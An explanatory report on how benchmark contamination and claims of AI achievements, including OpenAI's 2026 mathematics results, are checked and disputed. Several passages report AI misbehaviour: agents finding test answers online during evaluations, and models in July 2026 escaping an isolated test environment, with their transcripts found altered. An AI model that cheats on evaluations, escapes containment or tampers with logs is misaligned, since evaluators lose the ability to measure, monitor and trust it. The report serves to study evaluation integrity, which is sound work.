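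If the training data is secret, investigators can search the web instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The study flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences, along with the correct answer, appeared in search results, and 13.8% of the sample met this criterion. Developers could have collected those answers, but this doesn't establish that any particular model trained on them.

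In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the model Olmo 3, which its developers publish, for reworded versions of test questions. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in a Codeforces programming test and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. When they reproduced the filters that developers use, the best one removed only 6.5% of the reworded Codeforces problems, and all the filters together removed less than 1% of those for MBPP. Some of this overlap is coincidental, since MBPP includes tasks such as flattening a nested list, which might appear in any programming course. But they also found word-for-word copies of about half of another test, ZebraLogic. The Olmo team's own filtering had missed these copies, and the team has since removed them.

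### Comparing old problems with new ones

A model can't have trained on problems written after its training data was collected. In 2023 Horace He reported that GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the two groups were equally hard, the chance that the ten problems it solved would all be the old ones is 1 in 184,756. Luck is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the newer problems may have been harder.

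AI Snake Oil largely ruled out the possibility that newer problems were simply harder by testing GPT-4 only on problems from 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September, and the contests are unlikely to have become that much harder in a week. GPT-4 could also produce a link to a problem's contest when given only the problem's title and no internet access. However, OpenAI's published Codeforces score was not inflated, because OpenAI had used recent problems, on which GPT-4 did very poorly.

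Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, counted how often each problem appeared on GitHub and adjusted for its difficulty rating. GPT-4 did better on problems that appeared more often, but only among those from before its training cutoff. If widely copied problems were simply easier, the same link should have appeared among later problems. The later problems are weaker evidence, though, because GPT-4 solved few of them and people had had less time to copy them.

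Date splits have become harder to use. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that some leading models now have training cutoffs as late as June 2026, which leaves only a few months of new problems. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, state no cutoff. A single cutoff date can also mislead. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on general text up to September 2025, but the data for its later training ran to May 2026.

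### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test based on the order of a benchmark's questions. A language model assigns a probability to any text, including a whole benchmark. If the order of the questions is arbitrary, a model that never saw the benchmark should not tend to assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. A model trained on the published file may have learned the sequence of questions, which would raise the probability it assigns to the published order.

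With three questions there are six possible orders, so the published one has a one-in-six chance of coming out as the most probable by luck. Real benchmarks have far too many orders to try, so the tester compares the published order with m random shuffles. If b of the shuffles are more probable than the published order, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

The p-value is the chance that the published order would rank so high if the model had never seen it. With 19 shuffles, p is 1/20, or 0.05, if none beats the published order. If three do, p is 4/20, or 0.20, which is very weak evidence that the model has seen that order.

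With m shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would take billions of shuffles. Oren and colleagues avoided this by dividing the benchmark into blocks. For each block, they take the logarithm of the published order's probability and subtract the average for shuffled versions of the same block. If the model never saw the benchmark, these differences should average zero. If five blocks give differences of 2, 1, 3, 0 and 2, the mean is 1.6 with a standard error of about 0.51, which puts it 3.1 standard errors above zero. A one-sided t-test then gives a p-value of about 0.017. Five blocks are too few for a real test, and Oren and colleagues got the best results with 10 to 20.

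To check the method, they trained a small model from scratch on ordinary text with ten benchmarks planted in it. The test detected all seven benchmarks planted at least ten times and none of the three planted once. In further trials, the detection threshold was around four copies. They then tested four public models and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on one science benchmark. They rightly treated this as borderline, since 31 independent tests of clean models would have about a 3% chance of producing at least one p-value that low.

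*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every model except one. But the order of such benchmarks isn't always arbitrary. XQuAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, has several questions about each passage, and a model may assign a higher probability to an order that keeps these together even if it never trained on the benchmark. The one model that passed, the basic version of Google's Gemma, is some evidence against this explanation, because the grouping should have affected it too.

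A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the test misses reworded questions and developers could defeat it by shuffling the file before training. The test also requires the probabilities the model assigns to text, which most companies now withhold.

### Freshly written twins

Investigators can also write new questions that closely match the old ones. Scale AI did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of school arithmetic problems modelled on the popular benchmark GSM8K. A model that had only memorised GSM8K should do worse on the new set.

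Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 old questions right and 80% of 1,000 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so chance can't explain the ten-point gap. With only 100 questions in each set, the standard error would be 5 points, and the same gap would be much less convincing. The new questions may also be harder. Investigators can check this by giving both sets to people who haven't seen either, or to a model trained before either was published. If they also score eight points lower on the new questions, memory explains at most about two points of the original gap.

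Similar scores on seen and unseen questions don't rule out contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the half it hadn't seen. Comparing the two halves would have missed the contamination, because the model had become better at this kind of puzzle in general. It didn't improve on a separate set of detective puzzles, but its accuracy on those was close to chance.

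They then mixed in reworded MuSR questions at a more realistic rate of four in every 10,000 training examples. Accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. This shows that training on reworded or machine-written practice questions can raise accuracy, but not that it did so for Olmo 3 on MuSR, since a search of the model's real training data found nothing resembling those questions. The training examples also included worked reasoning by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which may account for part of the gain.

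*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) recommends choosing harmless changes to the test questions in advance, such as new names and numbers or an irrelevant extra sentence, and reporting scores with and without them. A large drop in score after the changes suggests that the model relied on a familiar pattern.

### Testing closed models in 2026

The latest methods work well on open models but badly on the commercial ones that people most want to test. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) ask a model to predict the next word of a passage, before and after showing it similar passages from the same collection. The extra passages usually improve predictions on unfamiliar text but tend to interfere with recalling the exact wording of memorised text. On eleven open models whose training data is known, a collection the model had seen scored higher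 than one it hadn't about 95% of the time. The method doesn't require the company to provide probabilities.

The test failed when Lau and colleagues tried it on five commercial models. Two Claude models mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and predicted the right word only about 1% of the time. For Kimi and two DeepSeek models, text they had very probably seen scored much the same as text from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than new material on any of the five, but this is very weak evidence that they never saw it. A strong model predicts most words correctly without the extra passages, so adding them rarely changes its answer.

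Developers know what they trained their models on but disclose little about it. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five routes by which answers can leak: the questions themselves, the documents behind them, later news of the outcome, familiar patterns, and discovery during the test. They had outside reviewers read 41 model reports and evaluation papers, and the reviewers found none that addressed all five routes, though they often disagreed about individual entries.

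### How SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. The model has to fix 500 real bugs from twelve public Python projects, and hidden tests check each fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company also used such tasks to judge whether a model could act autonomously, as part of its framework for dangerous abilities.

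OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, one that made scores too low and one that made them too high. Faulty tests made them too low. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some hidden tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. If all 82 tasks were impossible, nobody could honestly score more than 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

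Contamination made the score too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description left out. The reasoning also included roughly which later version of the software had introduced that parameter.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks, and published an example from each. In the strongest, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected line of code and its position in the file after receiving little more than the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 received a hint that revealed most of the fix, but it also supplied a condition about missing passwords that wasn't in the hint. The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker because the model recited code that the fix deleted, which it could have learned from any earlier copy of the project.

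This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI didn't estimate how much this raised their scores. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a result in which models, given only the bug report, could name the faulty file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on other projects. The gap gives some idea of the effect, though some of it may exist because the other projects are harder to navigate.

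OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, while the best model had passed 80.3%. At least a tenth of the tasks must therefore have been passed despite being broken. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. For others, the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the task left out.

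### Answers found during the test

An agent with internet access can find answers during a test even if the benchmark is newer than the model and its answers were not in the training data. In late 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old transcripts for such cases. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that agents had succeeded by finding answers online in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Those averages include many older models that never succeeded this way. CAISI found four cases on Cybench, three of them by GPT-5, the most capable OpenAI model in the sample.

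The rate can be much higher if the model can access the answers during the test. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the test environment for one set of 300 programming tasks still contained later versions of the code, including the official fixes. After these were deleted, none of the eight models retested scored higher, and the largest fall was 8.0 points, for Claude Opus 4.7.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web to answer medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark, one agent came across the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions, and it got 97.5% of those right. Their claim that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4% is less secure. The figure matches the gap between the agent's 24.8% on 149 questions from a harder exam and its 20.8% on the 77 questions where no suspicious pages turned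 up. With so few questions, that gap could easily be due to chance. On MedMCQA the agent did better when its search results were clean, probably because it searches more when a question is hard.

Examiners can prevent most of these leaks by cutting off the internet, supplying the necessary software in advance and deleting later versions of the code. They should also review the transcripts, since checking the benchmark can't show what happened in a particular run. But transcripts may not be enough. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, and outside investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. Examiners therefore also need a separate record of network traffic, stored where the model can't reach it.

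### The Erdős claims of October 2025

Finding a published answer can be valuable if nobody presents it as new. In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney used ChatGPT to look for papers about one of the Erdős problems and learned that somebody had already solved it. According to Scientific American, he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then found lost solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another eleven.

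Sellke accurately announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*), because GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. On his site, "open" meant only that he was unaware of a published solution. Weil deleted the post.

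The papers settled the matter without a statistical test. GPT-5 hadn't hidden its sources, since it had been asked to find references. Olson (2025) therefore overcorrected in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* by writing that the model had passed off answers from the internet "as its own", when it was Weil's announcement that had presented them that way.

The search itself was useful because specialists had missed these papers. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) credits the model with finding work by its underlying ideas even when the wording differed. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom had also started his list partly to clear away obscure problems and leave a core of hard ones. Scientific American reported that AI had since helped move about 100 problems to the solved column, mostly through literature searches, though in many cases models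 had combined known theorems into new or better solutions.

Given this episode, *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) is too confident in saying that the solutions to its unsolved problems can't be in any training data. A solution could also have reached a developer privately, through a user's chats. Even a genuinely open problem stops being a clean test once someone publishes a solution. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that later models may train on these proofs.

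## What a machine-checked proof shows about who did the work

OpenAI released many of its October 2026 proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, which all but ends disputes about whether a proof is correct. But a correct proof can still come with a false account of who found it, and people who argue about an AI proof may be asking any of four questions:

- Is the proof valid?
- Does the formal statement mean the same as the public claim?
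- How much did people contribute?
- Where did the ideas come from?

Lean checks only whether a proof is valid. If a mathematician dictated a proof to a model line by line, the file could be identical to one the model wrote alone, and Lean would accept both. Passing the check is therefore not evidence for or against hidden help.

### How Lean checks a proof

An author, human or machine, writes a formal statement and then a proof of it. Lean expands the proof into small steps, and a short program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The check works even if the author is careless or dishonest, because only the kernel has to be right. Programmers have written independent kernels, so a false proof would have to pass more than one.

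An author could still cheat by adding an axiom that assumes the conclusion. A commenter on Peter Woit's blog post *A Modest Proposal* (2026) worried that OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations might hide such an axiom in a million lines of Lean. Anyone can check for one with a single command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so an extra one is easy to spot.

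OpenAI made this kind of check easy when it published ten mathematical results around the start of August 2026. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, describes an index file that lists twelve main theorems, with the location of each and the axioms it uses. A reader can learn what OpenAI proved by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so human peer review had yet to begin.

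### Whether the statement matches the claim

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. If an author forgets the word "positive", zero is allowed, and a system can "disprove" the theorem in one line, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Some of Lean's conventions can also mislead authors. For natural numbers, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, so a statement that assumes ordinary subtraction may be true or false for reasons unrelated to the problem.

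A person therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls this the crucial part of the checking that humans must still do. A tool called Comparator makes this easier. Someone readers trust writes the statement in a short challenge file, and Comparator checks that the developer's proof establishes exactly that statement without unapproved axioms.

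The match matters a good deal for Navier–Stokes. These equations describe how fluids move, and the open question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that a smooth flow always stays smooth, in unbounded space (A) and in a repeating box (B). C and D are that it can break down in those same two settings, and they allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

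OpenAI proved statements C and D of the Navier-Stokes prize problem, whose terms explicitly allow an outside force. TNW's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a breakdown under such a force meets those terms, and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the money as a sign of doubt. But Charles Fefferman, who wrote the terms, told Quanta that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". OpenAI has shown that a fluid can blow up when something pushes it in just the right way, which is a weaker result than a blowup with no push at all. OpenAI's announcement mentions the force, so readers can see which result it is claiming.

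### How much people contributed

Terence Tao and other mathematicians keep a public page of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It has separate lists for solutions that AI systems found, joint work with people, literature searches, and translations of existing proofs into Lean. The mathematicians also warn there that people seldom report failed attempts. A count of "Erdős problems solved by AI" would hide these differences. An October 2025 announcement by OpenAI's Kevin Weil hid them too, by presenting already published solutions as new.

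Almost any entry on that page could come with a Lean proof. In January 2026, OpenAI and Harmonic, a company whose system writes proofs in Lean, said they had solved an Erdős problem. TechSpot reports that some mathematicians found the result close to earlier human work and questioned whether the approach was new. Checking the proof in Lean couldn't settle that question, because a proof can be valid even if its ideas are borrowed.

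OpenAI's ten August results resolved three more of the problems, numbers 146, 180 and 183, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each result. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. OpenAI also published a model-written account that "reconstructs how the proof came together" from reasoning the company kept private. Willison thought this was a decent level of transparency but wanted the prompts too. The prompts matter because a reconstruction can be accurate about the mathematics and still leave out what people typed during the run.

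### The 372 results of October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom's figure of more than 700 proofs presumably counts something different, such as several proofs per problem. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results, or roughly 156, came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

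OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried, which it had not done in August. The model attempted about 4,000 and produced something publishable on 9% of them and a full solution to about 6%. Leech and colleagues call this "insanely impressive", but it is far below the 45% rate OpenAI had announced earlier.

There is much less evidence about steering. OpenAI said that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the 372 results came with their prompts, and that those ten also had a compressed summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions the ten summaries but not the prompts.

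Ten prompts are too few to confirm OpenAI's description, even if none of them contains hints. If an outsider had drawn the ten at random and found no steering, staff could still have steered about a quarter of all the results, because a random sample of ten would miss steering at that rate about 5% of the time. Finding no steering in a random sample of 60 would lower the limit on the share of steered results from about a quarter to below 5%. There is no indication that anyone drew these ten at random, so they are even weaker evidence.

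OpenAI reported an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, and Leech and colleagues infer that OpenAI can't have used the huge teams of agents it had used a month earlier. The arithmetic supports this inference. Three hours for each of 372 results is about 1,100 hours, while 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would use 880,000 agent-hours, so even one such run would have pushed the average far above three. The average doesn't rule out a hint from a mathematician, which would take almost no computing power.

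A week before the release, nine academics had set out what such an announcement should contain. They formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) after OpenAI approached some of them about an external board, and AGMAI states that they work independently and without pay. Their *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. For every result, the group asks the company to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. The group also asks how the company chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. OpenAI said the group's advice had informed its release, which partly met the request about failures but fell well short on prompts.

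### The race to solve Navier–Stokes

The biggest dispute over provenance concerns the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI published on 8 September 2026. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been working together on closely related problems for about a year, in what they describe as a personal collaboration. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

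Both they and OpenAI used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Spain. Quanta explains that the two mathematicians stack infinitely many layers of fluid motion, which blow up in combination although no single layer does. Each layer needs only a smooth outside force, but the combined force is rough, which the prize doesn't allow. The remaining step was to keep the combined force smooth.

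OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Buckmaster's public statement and press reports together give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity |
| 22 August | They have a Lean-checked proof |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
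| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium problems have been solved, and launches its agents |
| 5 September | The agents finish a Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | GPT-6 Astra finishes the Lean version, and OpenAI tells Buckmaster and Alpöge about the result |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish, and Buckmaster makes his concerns public |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |

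According to OpenAI, its staff steered the agents a fair amount. They gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem, along with some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler equations with no outside force and produced a blowup after about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used Codex to collect each group's best insights, which they passed on to the agents. Partway through, they also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

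The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and had received this guidance. OpenAI had a proof 88 hours after launching the first agents. The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models produce. Willison (2026) calculated in a September post that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $6.5 million.

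OpenAI's staff decided which problem deserved the effort and which ideas to spread, but say the ideas came from the agents. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, added that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. If so, they probably couldn't have contributed much of the mathematics. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* quotes his first message to Alpöge, saying the model had produced the proof "with very little human input". That description is defensible for the mathematics but leaves out a lot of management. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him the model had only been given the problem statement, and that he learned about the team, the easier problems and the enormous computing power only during the call. The organisers of First Proof's second batch ruled out this kind of guidance by allowing no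 contact with a system after the run began.

### Buckmaster's concerns and OpenAI's replies

Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned of his and Alpöge's method and then raced to use it. He wrote that hearing OpenAI's blowup used an outside force "was a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else working that way. He said that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He had asked OpenAI whether its model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. By his account, OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He said he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used the drafts.

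On 8 September OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models. The next evening it went much further, telling the *New York Times* it was "impossible" that anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months had affected the system, even through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes that statement.

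Both statements could be true, though many readers would take the second as a retraction of the first. The first covers everything either mathematician did with any OpenAI product, while the second covers one person's prompts to one product since about 9 July. That period includes the breakthrough of 15 August, so if the second statement is accurate, it rules out the most valuable of Buckmaster's drafts. It doesn't cover Alpöge's use or the earlier months of the project. Buckmaster says the two had obtained a blowup with a smooth force for a simpler equation, which describes flow through porous material, before the August breakthrough. He doesn't say whether that was before July.

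OpenAI may have chosen two months because there is a fixed delay between collecting user data and training on it, which would let it exclude recent prompts without searching for them. This is a guess, since the quoted statement gives no reason.

### Weighing the evidence

The Euler proofs are good evidence against direct copying. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Euler equations can blow up with a smooth outside force, while OpenAI's agents proved that they can blow up without one. A force of zero is also smooth, so OpenAI's result is stronger, and its agents couldn't have obtained it by copying the other proof. TNW's report on the published proof reverses the two results, crediting Buckmaster and Alpöge with the version without a force.

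The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to judge. OpenAI says its proofs "differ significantly" from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution follows a similar method to theirs. Both descriptions could be accurate if the proofs share a strategy but differ in detail. Buckmaster and Alpöge had no full Navier–Stokes proof, only an unverified proof of an easier version, so at most their method could have leaked.

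Using the same method is weak evidence of a leak, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their approach and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The red flag Buckmaster describes is also less suspicious than it sounds, because Statements C and D allow an outside force and OpenAI says it assigned groups to them from the start. Still, Buckmaster knows the field, and he doubted that anyone would arrive at this direction within days from the problem statement alone.

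The training dates don't rule out the possibility that the model was trained on the drafts. OpenAI began training it thirteen days after the Euler breakthrough and was still training it while the agents worked. To rule this out, OpenAI would need to show that it stopped collecting training data before the drafts existed, or that it never collected the drafts. Neither statement gives the date when collection stopped.

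Denials of access are better evidence about the staff than about the model. OpenAI's Noam Brown wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the agents ran on high-security computers without live web access. Bubeck's first message to Alpöge supports Brown's account. In it, Bubeck promised Alpöge and Buckmaster "all the academic accolades" for the result, apparently because he believed that they had solved Navier–Stokes too. Someone who had read their drafts would have known that they hadn't. OpenAI offered them priority on 6 September, before Buckmaster went public, which weakens TNW's suggestion that a company which thought the allegation baseless would not have made the offer. This evidence doesn't show whether drafts influenced the model through training, which could happen without any employee reading them.

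OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, both say the company started this work because of a rumour, so that outside contribution is not in dispute. The rumour suggested that AI could now solve such problems and that spending millions might be worthwhile. Even if it had named Navier–Stokes and revealed that the equations blow up, it would have supplied log2(12), or about 3.6 bits, which is enough to pick one of six open Millennium problems and one of two answers. OpenAI says it tried all the open Millennium problems, so the rumour was probably vaguer than that. A few bits can still be very useful when they determine where to send 10,000 agents. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* quotes Tao's warning that "even the rumor of someone working on a massive problem" can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve it first.

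It is less clear whether the rumour included information about the method. Altman attributed the rumour to the internet, but Woit could find no online source as early as 1 September, and the first he knew of appeared on 4 September. He had also heard, and presents as hearsay, that news of Alpöge's progress reached OpenAI through colleagues, possibly with some information about the method. If OpenAI's staff heard about the method before they chose which ideas to spread among the agents, the rumour contributed more than motivation.

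On this evidence, direct copying looks unlikely. Influence through training remains possible, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how probable it is.

### What an audit would need

An auditor would have to examine every way the pair's ideas could have reached the proof. For the staff, that means checking the contents and dates of their messages about the rumour and of every prompt they sent. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge the prompts. That would help, but an auditor couldn't tell from the prompts alone what the staff already knew.

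The auditor would need the agents' complete logs, including every stored web page they opened. The logs must come from somewhere the agents couldn't alter them, because investigators found altered transcripts after OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July. Brown acknowledged that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on released products, not during evaluations.

Training is the hardest part to audit. An auditor would need the training data for every version of the internal model and for the model that ran Codex, because Codex condensed the agents' insights into new prompts. Searching for Buckmaster's name would find nothing if OpenAI had removed names, so the auditor would have to search for the mathematics. That search could still easily miss a reworded draft, as developers' filters miss reworded test questions.

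Specialists could meanwhile compare OpenAI's published proof with the private drafts without access to OpenAI. They should look for oddities that appear in both but in no earlier paper, such as the same mistake or the same arbitrary constant. Several such matches would be strong evidence of a leak, but finding none would be much weaker evidence against one, because a model can learn an idea without copying its wording.

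TNW reported soon after the announcement that no independent process had tested the competing accounts, and no audit seems to have appeared since. AGMAI advises companies on how to release results but has no power to inspect their records. Woit called on mathematicians to demand OpenAI's training data, prompts and dates, just as experimental scientists demand a description of the apparatus.

Buckmaster and Alpöge could settle part of the question by saying which OpenAI plans and data settings they used. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* explains that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. Buckmaster has said he paid OpenAI from his research funds, but not which plan he used. If both mathematicians' accounts were excluded from training for the whole project, and OpenAI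 honoured those settings, their drafts could not have entered the training data through Codex. The main open question would then be how much OpenAI's staff had heard about the method.

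## Independent attempts to reproduce a result

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its Navier–Stokes run, which needed a private model and millions of dollars' worth of computing. Outsiders can check a claim much more directly if the developer releases the model or the code. Sometimes they need only the output, such as a faster program or a reported software vulnerability. If they can't reproduce the result, they can look for what the original run had that theirs lacked.

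### Released models that didn't match the tested ones

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer of the startup OthersideAI announced Reflection 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that he had trained to check its answers before giving them. He called it the world's top open-source model and released its weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) so anyone could run it.

Within days the testing company Artificial Analysis got much lower scores than Shumer had published. He blamed an error in uploading the weights, according to Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI*, and gave a few testers private access to a version on a server. That version did better, but The Decoder (2024) reports that Artificial Analysis couldn't confirm which model it was using. New weights posted online afterwards did significantly worse than the private version. An upload error could reasonably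 explain the first gap, but it is a weak explanation for the second, because a developer with a working copy on a server can upload that copy.

Users suspected that the server was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and returning its answers, partly because some replies referred to Claude. Those replies support the suspicion but don't prove it, because a model trained on text written by Claude may also call itself Claude. According to IBM, Shumer apologised five days after making his claims, writing "I got ahead of myself".

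Nearly a month after the launch, Sahil Chaudhary released the weights, the training data, and the training and testing code. Shumer had invested in Chaudhary's company, Glaive, which had supplied the training data. According to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024), Chaudhary had found a bug in the test code that inflated some scores. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%. The score on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark, fell from 99.2% to 95.2%, which means about six times as many wrong answers. Of the other four scores, two fell slightly and two rose. Shumer conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported", in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024).

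Chaudhary denied that the server had ever used Claude and said he could reproduce some of the odd replies without it. A sceptic on Reddit pointed out that he'd had a month to train a model that would call itself Claude. Running the October release shows what that model can do, but not what was on the server in September. To settle that, an outsider would have needed to inspect the server at the time or compare the October weights with a hash published at the launch.

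When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it advertised a score that put the model second on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Meta disclosed in the small print that the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which people couldn't download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the downloadable version to its ranking. That version was in 32nd place about a week after the launch.

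Here, unlike in Epoch AI's retest of o3, the complaint was that the two models differed. Both ranks could be accurate, but a developer choosing a model to download needed to know the lower one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena. LMArena replied that companies that submit fewer variants aren't being treated unfairly. This answers a complaint about access, but not the concern that the best variant's score was partly luck. LMArena could check for luck by collecting new votes on that variant. The part of its lead that came from luck would tend to disappear, while any advantage from tuning it to a style that voters like would remain.

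### A perfect score on MIT coursework

Outsiders can sometimes refute a result by reading the code and data before rerunning anything. Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 scored 100% on 288 questions from mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science courses. They had picked the questions at random from a larger collection, leaving out any with images.

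GPT-4 scored 90% without help. The researchers then repeated the questions it had got wrong, first with worked solutions to the three most similar questions and then with further instructions, until every answer earned full marks. GPT-4 also marked each answer by comparing it with the official solution.

Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, came across the paper on the morning of 16 June 2023 and suspected the data within two hours. They found ten questions that could not be answered from the information given, so an honest score could not have exceeded about 96.5%. Some of the worked examples were also almost identical to the test question, so GPT-4's prompt already contained the answer.

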